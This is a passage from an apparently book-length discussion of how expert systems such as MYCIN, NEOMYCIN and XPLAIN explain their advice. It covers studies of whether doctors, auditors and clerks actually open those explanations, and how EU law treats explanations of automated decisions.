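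Hasling, Clancey and Rennels (1983), in *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, describe the finished strategy as 30 tasks and 74 metarules. A task is something the program is trying to do, such as testing a hypothesis. A metarule is a rule for carrying out a task, usually by starting another task. None of them mentions medicine. When a metarule needs a medical fact, it looks in a separate store of diseases, findings and the relations between them. For example:

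```
Task           pursue a hypothesis
Metarule       if the hypothesis has unusual causes, pursue them
Hypothesis     bacterial meningitis
Medical store  unusual causes: gram-negative rods,
               Enterobacteriaceae, Listeria
Result         add all three to the list of hypotheses and
               pursue them in turn
```

With a different hypothesis, the same metarule would retrieve different causes. NEOMYCIN's builders only had to write the principle once, and the program could display it. MYCIN's builders had often written the same principle many times. Clancey and Letsinger found 40 pairs of MYCIN rules that differed only in how much weight they gave circumstantial evidence when laboratory evidence was also available.

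### Concrete and abstract answers to WHY

While NEOMYCIN ran, it kept an audit trail. For each task, it recorded what the task was about and which metarule had started it. For each metarule that succeeded, it recorded the relevant details, including any question the metarule had led to and the user's answer. When the user typed WHY, the program found the metarule responsible for the current task and used the record to fill in an English template.

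NEOMYCIN could fill an explanation template with the details of the case or leave it general. In a sample consultation, the program asks how severe a patient's headache is. If the user asks WHY, the concrete answer is that the program is trying to characterise the information it has just received, and that severity is a characterising feature of headache. The abstract answer gives the same purpose but refers only to a feature of the most recent finding. Hasling and colleagues considered concrete answers more suitable during a consultation and abstract ones useful for teaching, since a student could apply the general principle to another case.

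The same task could also produce different explanations. When the program asked about fever, it explained that it was trying to decide whether the patient had an infection and that fever is strongly associated with infection. Ten questions later it asked about granulomas (small clumps of inflamed tissue) and explained that a history of them makes tuberculosis more likely. Both questions came from the task of testing a hypothesis, but the medical links differed in strength, so different metarules applied.

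The table below compares one of NEOMYCIN's most strategic answers with a typical MYCIN answer. Both are condensed from examples in Hasling and colleagues' paper.

| | MYCIN | NEOMYCIN |
|---|---|---|
| Question to the user | Does the patient live in a crowded environment? | Has the patient been in hospital recently? |
| Purpose given after WHY | To find which organisms might be causing the infection | To complete the picture with a general look at medical history and the body's systems |
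| Reason given after WHY | Rule 533: the patient has bacterial meningitis and the stain showed no organisms, so crowding would be weak evidence (0.2) for *Neisseria* | Some general questions that could help with the diagnosis remain unasked |
| Still missing | Why crowding favours *Neisseria*, and why the question comes now | Which diseases a hospital stay would suggest, and why |

NEOMYCIN's answer is easier to read and shows the doctor what stage the diagnosis has reached, but MYCIN's answer contains more that a doctor can check. A specialist could object that the patient's meningitis may not be bacterial, or that 0.2 is too low, but would find it hard to dispute NEOMYCIN's statement that general questions can be helpful. The comparison is a little unfair to NEOMYCIN, since its answer about fever did contain a medical claim, though it gave no mechanism. Clancey wrote in 1986 that the project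 concentrated on strategy and structure, and that he tried to steer physicians away from "the bottomless pit of support explanations". NEOMYCIN's answers thus addressed the problem with the steroids rule much better than the problem with the tetracycline rule.

Strategic explanations could still help a doctor catch errors that MYCIN's traces did little to expose, such as never considering the right disease. A NEOMYCIN user could ask which hypotheses the program was considering, and could type HOW to see which stages of the diagnosis it had finished and which it was working on. If a patient might have a brain abscess and the list of hypotheses didn't include one, the doctor could notice the omission and intervene, but would have to think of the abscess without the program's help.

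### Control that stayed in the code

Hasling and colleagues found that explanations broke down wherever control remained hidden. Some LISP functions still performed actions directly, and some medical rules still invoked other rules without going through a task, so the explanation program could not properly account for these steps. The group therefore rewrote two functions inherited from MYCIN, for acquiring new data and applying rules, as tasks and metarules. After that, the explanations matched the program's behavior more closely.

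This lesson applies to any system that generates explanations from a record of the rules it used. The record accurately describes only the parts of the program that leave entries in it. A reader who sees an orderly chain of rules can't tell that an unrecorded function made one of the choices.

Recording everything can make explanations less useful. Once applying a rule was itself a task, the answer to WHY could be that the program always asks the user before trying rules. This was accurate but of no use to most people, and the doctor had to ask again to reach anything medical. A later version of the explanation program skipped tasks that were only about applying rules and mentioned those that moved attention to something new, such as a particular hypothesis. Clancey thought this worked well, but the reader no longer saw the full record.

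The group also found a practical limit to writing the program as rules. In one experiment, Clancey and Conrad Bock rewrote even the interpreter, the code that runs the metarules, as rules. The program became about ten times slower and the procedure became too obscure to read or maintain, so they went back to the original interpreter. Clancey also acknowledged in a 1983 paper that the metarules for choosing among certain kinds of evidence ran in an arbitrary order, because the group had no theory for ranking them. A user who asked about that order would have met the same problem as with the rule numbers, this time in the metarules.

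### Did the new explanations help anyone?

Hasling and colleagues devote one sentence to trials of the explanations, reporting that people need to understand the medical concepts before they can appreciate an explanation of strategy. They don't say who took part, what the participants did or how anyone judged appreciation. The finding is plausible, since hearing that the program is refining its hypotheses means little if you don't know what the hypotheses are. It is also a problem for a teaching project, because students are the readers who know the least medicine. For oversight, it suggests that specialists would benefit more than novices, but one sentence without numbers is weak evidence.

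In *Acquiring, Representing, and Evaluating a Competence Model of Diagnostic Strategy*, Clancey (1985) evaluates NEOMYCIN at much greater length, though he says he has no "formal, completed experiments" to report. He treats the program as a model of how a physician diagnoses, and asks whether it reaches reasonable diagnoses, whether its explanations resemble an expert teacher's, whether it reasons as people do, and how much of diagnosis it covers.

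Clancey reports that NEOMYCIN's diagnoses were reasonably close to MYCIN's on the ten meningitis cases from the 1979 evaluation. This is some evidence that the redesign had not damaged the program, but it doesn't show that the diagnoses were right, because NEOMYCIN could have inherited MYCIN's mistakes. The group also ran cases that began with very similar symptoms but had different correct diagnoses, to check that the program changed its line of questioning when it should.

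The evidence on explanations is weaker. In a prototype, the program's level of description was "apparently close" to the expert's terms. Clancey proposed a harder test, which was to use NEOMYCIN's model to predict when a teacher would interrupt a student and what the teacher would say. The group had transcripts of six classroom cases, but the test needed either more cases within the program's area or a program that covered a wider area. Even a perfect result would have shown only that the explanations resembled a good teacher's, and the test would not have measured whether reading them improved anyone's decisions.

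NEOMYCIN's explanations were fairly faithful to what the program did, but they did not record how Beckett thought. Clancey writes that experts take shortcuts and don't consciously go through all the steps, and that much of his own confidence in the procedure came from mathematical reasoning about sets of hypotheses, which the expert never mentioned. A student could reasonably use the explanations as a method to follow but should not take them as an account of how an expert thinks.

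One clear benefit again went to a developer. Because the strategy was explicit, Clancey could work through it step by step and check whether it would always consider the right diagnosis. He discovered that a metarule was missing and that, for some hypotheses, NEOMYCIN never went back to examine the broader categories above them. He found this fault without running a case that exposed it, but he had designed the strategy himself and was looking for gaps in it. Later researchers compared traces, justifications and strategic explanations in experiments with actual readers.

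### XPLAIN and justification by construction

William Swartout, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took a different approach to the missing justifications. He started with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that adjusted doses of the heart drug digitalis. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, he argues that translating a program's code or trace into English can describe what the program did but usually can't show why that was reasonable. The programmer needs the justifying knowledge to write the program, but it is left out of the finished code, which runs without it.

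Swartout's system, XPLAIN, was designed to keep that knowledge. Wallis and Shortliffe (1982), in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, summarise how it worked. An expert supplied a model of the medical domain and general principles. A "writer" program used these to build the advice program and recorded its own decisions as it went. XPLAIN then explained the advice using that record, the model and the principles.

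For the invented carer's benefit, someone using an ordinary rule engine would type in the rule that a full-time carer gives at least 35 hours of care a week. In a system like XPLAIN, they would instead enter the principle that care counts as full-time when it takes as many hours as a full-time job, and the fact that a full-time job is 35 hours a week. The writer would combine them into the rule and record how it did so. A clerk who asked about the threshold would get the principle and the fact. If the standard working week fell to 30 hours, someone would change the fact and run the writer again, which would update both the rule and its justification.

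This is an advantage over Clancey's small program, in which the justifications were stored alongside rules that did not depend on them. XPLAIN's justification recorded how the rule came to be in the program. But the writer took the principles and the domain model as premises, and did not establish those either. If Parliament had never intended to tie the benefit to the working week, the clerk would get a justification that was clear and faithful but wrong.

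XPLAIN still had to decide how much to tell each reader, so it kept track of which kinds of user would be interested in each piece of code. Wallis and Shortliffe built a prototype that instead had users rate their expertise from 1 to 10, and left out steps that were too simple or too complex for them. For example, a chain of eight concepts led from an overactive parathyroid gland to kidney stones, but a user at level 3 was told only that the gland causes high blood calcium, which causes kidney stones. Users could ask for more detail.

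The shorter version is easier to follow, but it can hide the weakest step in the argument. In the full chain, the step from high calcium in the urine to calcium stones has a certainty factor of only 0.5. The level 3 answer merges this step into a plain statement that high blood calcium causes stones. A novice probably needs the shorter chain, but an overseer would want to know that this step was doubtful.

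### Clancey's second thoughts

In 1993, Clancey still thought that the division into strategy, structure and support "holds up", but he had changed his mind about what support is. In his 1983 analysis, he had thought of a justification as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. He now preferred to call it a design rationale, a record of why the builders wrote the rule as they did, including what was wrong with the earlier version and how people had been using it. He argued that people can construct any number of justifications for or against a rule as circumstances change.

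The tetracycline rule supports his argument, perhaps more than he intended. His 1983 paper gives the age limit as eight, and his later accounts give it as seven. The chain from chelation to stained teeth explains why young children shouldn't take the drug, but it is consistent with either limit. A physician deciding whether to give it to a child of seven and a half would learn more from a record of who chose the limit, on what evidence, and whether anyone disagreed.

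The causal chain is still needed. Tetracycline stains growing teeth whatever the builders were thinking, and a physician who knows this can predict what will happen if they break the rule. A design rationale could also be an accurate history of a bad decision. For oversight, the causal chain helps a reader judge an exceptional case, while the rationale helps them judge how far to trust a threshold or category that somebody had to choose.

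Clancey also regretted treating explanation as a transfer of knowledge from experts, through the program, to people who lacked it. That view made little allowance for users who had knowledge the program lacked. He now thought students needed to learn where a model such as NEOMYCIN's list of diseases came from, what it glossed over and how experts settled their disagreements about it.

If he could start again, he wrote, he would take the original MYCIN to the medical school before building GUIDON. He would show students some cases that it handled well, then challenge them to find new cases in the clinic that it got wrong and explain why it failed. Students would have to recognise a wrong answer, as a physician overseeing MYCIN would, and trace it to a bad or missing rule.

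## What users ask for, and whether they look at explanations in practice

In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) asked physicians what they would want from a program that gave medical advice, and the physicians ranked explanation first.

### The 1981 survey

The survey covered 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980. The other 61 came from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated local physicians, of whom 41% replied. Nearly half of the 146 had no experience with computers.

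The physicians rated 15 statements about what an advice program should be able to do. The scale ran from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). These are eight of the average ratings:

| The program should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
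| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| demand little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

The two statements on accuracy required perfection, so the responses don't show that physicians cared more about explanations than about accuracy. A physician could easily reject "never make an incorrect diagnosis" and still want a program that is usually right. The list had no statement such as "should be right as often as a specialist", and nobody had to choose between a program that was right 90% of the time and gave no reasons, and one that was right 80% of the time and explained itself. Teach and Shortliffe go further than their data when they call it clear that physicians will reject a program that gives dogmatic advice, however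 accurate it is.

The demands varied little between groups of physicians, and attendees who repeated the questionnaire after the course ranked them in the same order, though they had become more demanding overall. This makes it less of a problem that the course attracted physicians interested in computers and was taught by people who built advice programs. A more serious weakness is that "explain" can mean several things. A physician who ticked "strongly agree" might have wanted MYCIN's rules, the missing chain behind the tetracycline rule, or a conversation like one with a consultant. Teach and Shortliffe recommend explanations that are "understandable and persuasive", but a persuasive explanation of a wrong diagnosis would make oversight worse.

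Surveys like this also have trouble distinguishing what people want from what they would use. *Identifying Explanation Needs*, a 2025 paper on explanations in everyday software, describes two biases. When researchers offer a particular explanation, people tend to accept it because there seems to be no downside. When researchers ask an open question, people have to imagine which explanations they might have wanted. Many of the physicians surveyed in 1980 were imagining the whole program. Their answers are good evidence that a program without explanations would have put them off, but weak evidence that they would have typed WHY with a patient waiting. "Demand little effort" came only ninth out of 15, yet effort turned out to matter a great deal once researchers recorded what people did.

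In *Anticipating the Second Decade*, Shortliffe and Clancey set out seven steps for evaluating a medical advice program, including testing whether clinicians return to it when they don't have to. They report that researchers had tested most systems only on whether the advice matched that of experts. A later step is to test whether physicians follow the advice, but no step tests whether they reject it when it is wrong.

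### When people open an explanation

By 1993, designers had been adding explanations to expert systems for well over a decade. In a doctoral thesis that year, *An experimental investigation of the use of explanations provided by knowledge-based systems*, Dhaliwal objected that there was still no evidence that users looked at these explanations or benefited from doing so. ("Knowledge-based system" is a broader term for an expert system.) Dhaliwal gave 80 novices and experts a financial analysis program and recorded which explanations they used.

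People looked at explanations least when they strongly agreed or strongly disagreed with the program, and most when they were somewhere in between. This is a sensible use of time, but it is a problem for oversight because explanations that people have to request will mostly reach those who already have doubts. If the carer's income of 1,380 is wrong but looks typical, the clerk will agree with the decision, have no reason to open the trace, and pay the claim. A clerk who is sure that the program is wrong will reject its decision without reading the trace, even if the decision was well founded.

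Dhaliwal's participants also used explanations of a finished conclusion more than general ones offered beforehand. They used strategic explanations, the kind NEOMYCIN was built to give, significantly less than explanations of why and how. Experts and novices opened a similar proportion of the available explanations but preferred different types.

Gregor and Benbasat (1999), in *Explanations from intelligent systems*, reviewed the research on explanation use, most of it on knowledge-based systems. They concluded that explanations matter to users when something looks anomalous, when they want to learn, or when they need specific knowledge to do their part of the task. Even then, people leave explanations unopened if getting them takes too much effort. This effort adds to the work of verification, since the clerk must decide that the trace is worth opening before checking the income against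 the payslips.

The best evidence on how effort affects people's use of explanations comes from Mao's *An experimental study of the use and effects of hypertext-based explanations* (1995), which compared two versions of a financial analysis program. Both contained the same information, but one presented explanations as ordinary text and the other as hypertext, with links to the knowledge behind a conclusion. The participants were 26 experienced professionals and 29 accounting students. Both groups asked for significantly more of the deeper explanations with hypertext, but only about 37% of those requests came while the person was making a judgment. The rest were about concepts in the abstract, which is closer to studying than to checking a conclusion.

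Whether people use explanations may also depend on their role. Gregor, in *Explanation from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving*, studied 41 users of a working personal financial planning program. They used explanations more when the problem required them to contribute to the solution, especially if they had explored the explanations more fully in an earlier, guided session. People who opened more explanations also tended to solve the problems better, although the better problem-solvers may just have been more curious. The study gives some support for training clerks on traces first and giving them a real part in the decision if an office wants them to read the traces.

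More recent studies also report why users don't look at explanations. In *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), six users of a tutoring program never opened its explanations of why it had given them a hint. They said that the hints were clear enough or that they didn't want an explanation. That seems reasonable for a study hint, but people can skip the explanation of a wrong diagnosis for the same reasons.

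People may also avoid explanations out of self-interest. Harvard's D3 research institute describes an experiment in which participants assessed borrowers with the help of an AI model. About 80% chose to see the model's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Participants who earned more when loans were repaid were keener to see the scores and more likely to avoid the explanations, especially if they had heard that these might involve race and gender. The model wasn't an expert system, but the result applies to any explanation that people can choose not to open. If an organisation rewards staff for results that an explanation might call into question, some will prefer not to see the explanation.

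### Usage logs from doctors' surgeries

Several clinical systems apply rules from treatment guidelines to patients' electronic records and log what doctors do in everyday practice. The Dutch system NHGDoc compares a patient's record with the national guidelines and alerts the doctor when the two differ. For *Exposure to and experiences with a computerized decision support intervention*, Lugtenberg, Pasveer and colleagues (2015) collected a year of server data from 229 general practices and sent the doctors a questionnaire.

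Of the doctors who replied, 80% agreed that systems of this kind were useful sources of advice, but the server data showed that users opened the alerts in 0.35% of cases, with no upward trend during the year. The doctors reported heavier use, with 11% saying they used the alerts often or always and only 51% saying they never or rarely did. About half of the doctors invited replied, and they may have been the keener ones, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

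A Belgian trial of a similar system, EBMeDS, found the same contrast. In *Computerized clinical decision support system for diabetes in primary care*, Heselmans, Delvaux and colleagues (2020) interviewed 21 physicians and analysed the answers of the 14 whose patients were included in the trial's results. All but one of the 14 were satisfied with the system. It let doctors request details about a reminder, but over the year nobody did so for a diabetes reminder. The published figures imply that doctors had few opportunities, with only about two different diabetes reminders per practice each month. Heselmans and colleagues also warn that faults in the logging prevent definite conclusions about how much doctors used the system.

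| System | What the user could open | How often users opened it |
|---|---|---|
| NHGDoc, Netherlands | an alert | 0.35% of cases |
| Stroke-prevention system | a notification with advice | 188 of 3,848 (5%) |
| EBMeDS, Belgium | details about a diabetes reminder | never in a year |
| Loan experiment | an explanation of a risk score | about 45% of participants |

The stroke-prevention figures come from *Effectiveness and usage of a decision support system to improve stroke prevention*, a trial in general practice. Use was highest in the first month and then fell steadily. Individual doctors also differed widely from the average, with some opening nearly every notification and others opening none.

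These rates are not comparable with one another, and the first two don't measure interest in explanations, because a doctor who doesn't open an alert hasn't seen the advice that would need explaining. Ignoring an alert isn't always a mistake, either. In the Belgian interviews, 36% of the physicians gave incorrect reminders as their main reason for neglecting them, and 29% gave lack of time. The system sometimes told a doctor to measure a patient's long-term blood sugar when a laboratory had just done so, because the result carried the wrong code. A derivation trace with the line "no recent blood sugar result" would have exposed the false premise, but the doctor probably knew about the test already and could dismiss the reminder without reading a trace.

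### Checking one case and auditing thousands

Even if doctors don't open the records, someone else can review them in bulk later. *Translation of evidence into kidney transplant clinical practice* describes a system that warns when a transplant patient's medication conflicts with a laboratory result. The system records each time a rule fired and how the physician responded, so that the team can later judge whether the alerts were relevant. Before release, the team tested the system's logic on fictitious and real patients, and the system caught only 76% of the conflicts it should have caught. The team fixed several bugs and repeated the tests until the system caught every conflict. The team could find these faults because it knew the right answers for the test patients, which a physician reading one alert doesn't know.

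A large teaching hospital has used such records both for single cases and in bulk. Its system warns prescribers about dangerous drug combinations and produced 38,409 alerts of the most severe kind between 2019 and 2021. According to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists made a recommendation in 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of these recommendations, so roughly 25 of every 1,000 reviewed overrides led to accepted advice. This case-by-case oversight caught some decisions that needed another look, but pharmacists had to read a great many that didn't.

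The bulk analysis revealed a different sort of error. A single pair of blood-thinning treatments accounted for almost half of all the alerts. Many false alarms arose because the program searched for the two drugs over too long a period, or because its rules ignored measurements such as the patient's heart rhythm. In each false alarm, a trace could have accurately shown that both drugs were on the patient's record and that a rule warned against combining them. The rule lacked a condition, as did the early version of MYCIN's Rule 037. A doctor's override deals with the alert for only one patient, but an auditor who sees the same override thousands of times can get the rule changed. The override rate alone wouldn't prove that the rule is bad, though, since tired doctors also override good alerts.

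Bulk records are even more useful for rules that fail to fire. One hospital system had a rule that suggested thyroid tests for patients who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for at least a year. Somebody changed the drug's internal code without updating the rule, so the alert stopped appearing for patients who started the drug after that. Doctors couldn't have found the error by opening a trace for an alert that never appeared, but a monthly count of alerts could have shown the decline.

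AHRQ PSNet's *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, a US government agency's summary of a case series and survey, reports that nearly all health systems experience such failures and that they often go undetected. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine cases in which alerts appeared wrongly or failed to appear because of how the rules handled a drug's route into the body. A common cause was a list of routes that included some by which a drug doesn't reach the whole body. A rule meant for tablets might then fire for a skin cream, and its trace would correctly show that the patient was taking the drug.

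The people who found these errors were mostly pharmacists, researchers and technical staff. That fits Gilbert's earlier judgment about expert systems, in *Explanation and dialogue*, that edited proof traces help with debugging but are of limited value to most users. Someone who has been refused a loan or a benefit usually faces an earlier problem, because the organisation that made the decision keeps the record.

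### What European law requires

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what people can demand under this article. In the case, C-203/22, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

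The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

A claimant with 32 hours of care a week could therefore get an explanation such as "With three more hours of care a week, you would have qualified." The claimant can check the 32 hours against a diary and look up whether 35 is still the legal threshold. The five-line derivation trace might also pass, because it is short and mentions only the claimant's data and the rules that mattered. MYCIN's reply with 17 rule numbers almost certainly wouldn't pass.

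The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. The printout in the earlier example, where a program decides claims by a statistical score and a second routine then chooses which legal conditions to print, would not meet that requirement, even if it helped the clerk. The judgment's purpose is to let people contest a decision. It doesn't require the company to show that its rules are good, so the claimant still has to argue that a threshold is out of date.

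Companies often object that their scoring methods are trade secrets. The Court held that a company must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. An authority may therefore see more of the record than the person the record concerns, but only for that one case.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article doesn't prescribe a derivation trace. A provider could offer one to help people interpret the output, but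 a trace that nobody opens would be a poor way to meet this duty. A separate article requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and those logs are closer to what the hospital's auditors used.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as credit scoring and decisions on public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the postponement in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).

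Some rule engines will remain outside Article 14 even then. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written entirely by people, but includes systems that draw inferences from encoded knowledge. MYCIN would probably count as AI under that test, but the three-rule program for carers probably wouldn't. The GDPR right to an explanation in C-203/22 depends instead on whether the decision was fully automated. If the office lets the carer program decide alone, the claimant can demand an explanation. If a clerk reviews each claim and makes the final decision, the claimant may lose that right, and Article 14 might not require the office to give the clerk any means of checking the program.

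## Experiments with expert-system explanations, 1987 to 2006

In *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, Lacave and Díez (2004) give two reasons why an expert system should explain its advice. Without an explanation, users could not reject the advice when it is wrong, and they would be reluctant to accept it when it is right. From the late 1980s, researchers tested explanations on auditors, insolvency specialists, hospital doctors and many students. Most of these experiments address only the second reason, because the researchers measured whether people moved towards the system's conclusion and seldom measured how often people rejected wrong advice.

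### Three explanations of one audit finding

*The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) compared traces with explanations of justification and strategy, which Clancey had found missing from MYCIN's traces. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated expert system that diagnosed problems in company accounts, and the study examined how the explanations changed their belief in the system's conclusions.

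An invented example shows how the three types differ. A company sets aside money, called an allowance for doubtful debts, to cover invoices that customers will probably never pay. The program concludes that the allowance is probably too low.

| Type | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Trace | Invoices over 90 days late rose from 8% to 15% of the total. The allowance stayed at 3%. Rule 12: if the late share rises by more than 5 points and the allowance does not rise, the allowance is probably too low. |
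| Justification | The longer an invoice goes unpaid, the less likely the customer is to pay it. A company with more old invoices should expect bigger losses and set more aside. |
| Strategic explanation | The program starts with figures that depend on managers' estimates, because errors are common there. It compares totals with last year's before it looks at single customers. |

An auditor could use each of these to catch a different mistake. With the trace, the auditor can compare the 15% with the invoices and might find that someone entered a large one under the wrong year. With the justification, the auditor might see that the general reason doesn't apply, because most of the late invoices were to a government department that pays slowly but always pays. From the strategic explanation, the auditor might notice that the program hasn't yet looked at individual customers.

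Ye and Johnson found that explanations made the advice more acceptable and that justification changed the auditors' beliefs most. This is plausible because an auditor already knows that old debts are risky and readily agrees when reminded of it. But the reminder would be just as true if the 15% were a typing error. A good justification of a rule can convince a reader of a conclusion about a particular company even when the company's figures in the program are wrong, and it gives the reader no figure to check. The most persuasive type of explanation is therefore not necessarily the best for catching errors.

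The experiment was small and measured belief, so it can't settle which type of explanation would have led to better audits. Ye and Johnson expect their findings to hold in other fields where decisions depend on judgment, have serious consequences and are hard to verify, and a convincing mistake would go undetected longest in those same fields.

A larger experiment gave a similar result. For *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, Everett (1994) had 260 students use a simulated expert system that matched products to manufacturing processes. Trace content helped readers repeat the program's reasoning (duplication), while justification content encouraged them to approve of it (ratification). Being able to repeat the steps of the carer claim puts a clerk in a fairly good position to find a bad one, but a clerk who has been led to approve of them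 may have stopped looking for errors.

Everett's students also rated the system easier to use when it included justifications, although the justifications did not make it easier to use. This is a reason to be careful with the surveys of the period, because if one attractive feature raises every rating, a high score for usefulness or clarity may show only that people liked the explanations.

Not every experiment found an advantage for justifications. Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006), in *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS*, describe an earlier forecasting experiment by Lawrence and others that used technical and managerial explanations. The technical explanation was close to a trace, since it covered the method behind the forecast and the reasons for choosing that method, while the managerial one covered what the forecast meant. People accepted more of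 the advice when it came with either kind of explanation.

Gönül and colleagues' own experiment varied only the wording of the explanations. They gave 116 business students 30 graphs, each with a forecast for the next period and a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Every student saw the same forecasts, but the explanations were either short or long and either confident or tentative. The researchers measured acceptance by how little the students adjusted the forecast. Long explanations and confident ones led students to accept more of the forecast ranges.

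The effect of tone means that acceptance is weak evidence of good judgment. Students adjusted the forecasts less when the explanation sounded confident, even though those forecasts were no more accurate, so the students were responding to style. MYCIN had at least tied "strongly suggestive evidence" to a number. In a system without such a link, a developer could raise acceptance by deleting "may" and "perhaps" from the templates, and readers would stop no more errors than before.

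### The explanation effect

Psychologists already knew that explaining why something might be true makes people more confident that it is true. In one experiment, people read about a clinical patient and then explained why a particular event, such as suicide, might have occurred later in the patient's life. Although they knew the event was hypothetical, they thought it more likely after explaining it. Researchers have found the same bias with elections, sporting events and theories about society.

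Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed such experiments and proposed a cause. To explain a possibility, people temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it accounts for the evidence. Meanwhile, they don't ask how well other possibilities would account for the same evidence. The first possibility therefore seems stronger than it should, and some of the extra confidence remains after the task. On this account, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true should increase their confidence in it.

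*The explanation facility and the explanation effect* (1995) applied this idea to expert systems. Considering the reasons for a program's conclusion may make people more likely to agree with it instead of prompting them to criticize it. Suppose the clerk reads the five lines that end in "pay the benefit". To follow them, the clerk takes the conclusion as given and sees how the income and the hours of care lead to it, so the claim seems sound. Nothing in this process prompts the clerk to think about the claimant's savings, so if the program lacked a rule about savings, the clerk could miss the omission.

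The clerk's situation differs from the classic experiments, though, because people in those experiments made up the explanation themselves, and a person who has invented a reason may be more attached to it than one who has read it on a screen. Koehler's account suggests that reading could be enough if the reader provisionally accepts the conclusion in order to follow the argument. But a suspicious clerk might read the same five lines looking for the weak one, and the account gives no reason to expect that kind of reading to raise confidence. Tešić and Hahn write that later research has consistently found that providing an explanation increases confidence in what is explained, and that simple explanations are among those people believe more readily. A trace with a missing rule is simpler than a complete one, so people may believe it more readily.

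An experiment on analogies suggests that confidence may rise for wrong conclusions as well as right ones, which could harm oversight. People judged how well pairs of stories matched. Some pairs had the same underlying structure, and others were alike only on the surface. People who wrote down reasons for their judgments rated the matches as sounder than a control group did, and they also became worse at telling real analogies from surface likenesses. However, the task was very different from reviewing a benefit claim.

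Auditors may also rely on a program for reasons unrelated to its explanations. Swinney (1999), in *Consideration of the social context of auditors' reliance on expert system output*, studied auditors judging loan loss reserves, the money banks hold against loans that may not be repaid. Auditors have to defend their judgments within the firm, and output based on experts' knowledge is easy to defend. Swinney found that auditors relied too much on the program, and more so when its output was negative. Accounting firms are cautious, so a negative conclusion is safer to agree with. An explanation might make little difference to these auditors, or they might value it mainly as documentation.

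### Professionals who followed the program

Many of these experiments used students as participants, and the expert systems were often mock-ups. *The Differential Use And Effect Of Knowledge-Based System Explanations* (Arnold, Clark and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment in which 146 insolvency professionals, who deal with companies that can't pay their debts, used a fully working system. Sixty-four were partners or managers, and 82 were more junior staff. The system offered general explanations while users entered information, and explanations of its recommendation afterwards.

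Users were more likely to follow the recommendation when the system had an explanation facility. The senior group made more use of the explanations that came after the recommendation, and the more of these they used, the more closely they followed the recommendation. This is the best evidence from the period that explanations affect experienced people doing their own kind of work. The link between heavier use and agreement is weaker evidence, since a partner already inclined to agree might have opened several explanations to write up the decision.

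The partners may have been right to be convinced, but adherence is a measure of acceptance, so it can't show whether they were.

*Knowledge-based Support in a Group Decision Making Context* (Nah and Benbasat, 2004) used a score that incorporated the program's viewpoint. Participants worked in groups on a loan application from a fictional company, Canacom. They used five years of its financial statements to rate six aspects of its condition from 1 to 10, including its ability to pay its short-term debts and the quality of its management. A simulated system, FINALYZER, provided analyses and explained why each conclusion mattered, how the program had reached it and where it fitted in the overall plan. Two accounting professors and five other people who tested FINALYZER didn't notice that it was simulated.

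FINALYZER's content came from six senior financial analysts, who also agreed on the ratings for Canacom that Nah and Benbasat used as the benchmark. Groups of novices ended up with ratings closer to the benchmark than groups of experts did (Nah and Benbasat called this closeness "congruence"), and the novices found the system more useful. The expert groups also reached less agreement among themselves. Nah and Benbasat conclude that such systems and their explanations support novices better than experts.

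The expert groups may instead have departed from the analysts' view because they correctly saw weaknesses in it. Nah and Benbasat suggest that experts are more critical but also more defensive of their own opinions. The experiment can't separate the two because Canacom was fictional, so there was no loan outcome to check the judgments against. A group that found a real mistake in FINALYZER's analysis would have lost points for it. The lack of an outside standard is more of a problem because Nah and Benbasat had earlier found that the explanations, more than the analyses, shifted groups' judgments. The explanations were evidently powerful enough to move people in either direction.

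### Explanations in the operating theatre

*An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference* (Suermondt and Cooper, 1993) reported the most encouraging results for oversight of these experiments. It took place in a hospital and involved six residents and seven medical students with some training in anaesthesia. A program called ALARM used monitor readings during surgery to calculate the probability of several emergencies. It was a Bayesian network, which stores how strongly each condition affects the probability of others, so it had no IF–THEN rules to print.

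A second program, INSITE, explained ALARM's results. It could show which findings supported a conclusion, which conflicted with it, which had the most influence, and what chain of intermediate conditions linked a finding to the conclusion. A trace of only successful rules doesn't list conflicting findings. If Koehler is right that people become overconfident because they consider only one possibility, INSITE's list of conflicting findings might be the most valuable part of its explanation.

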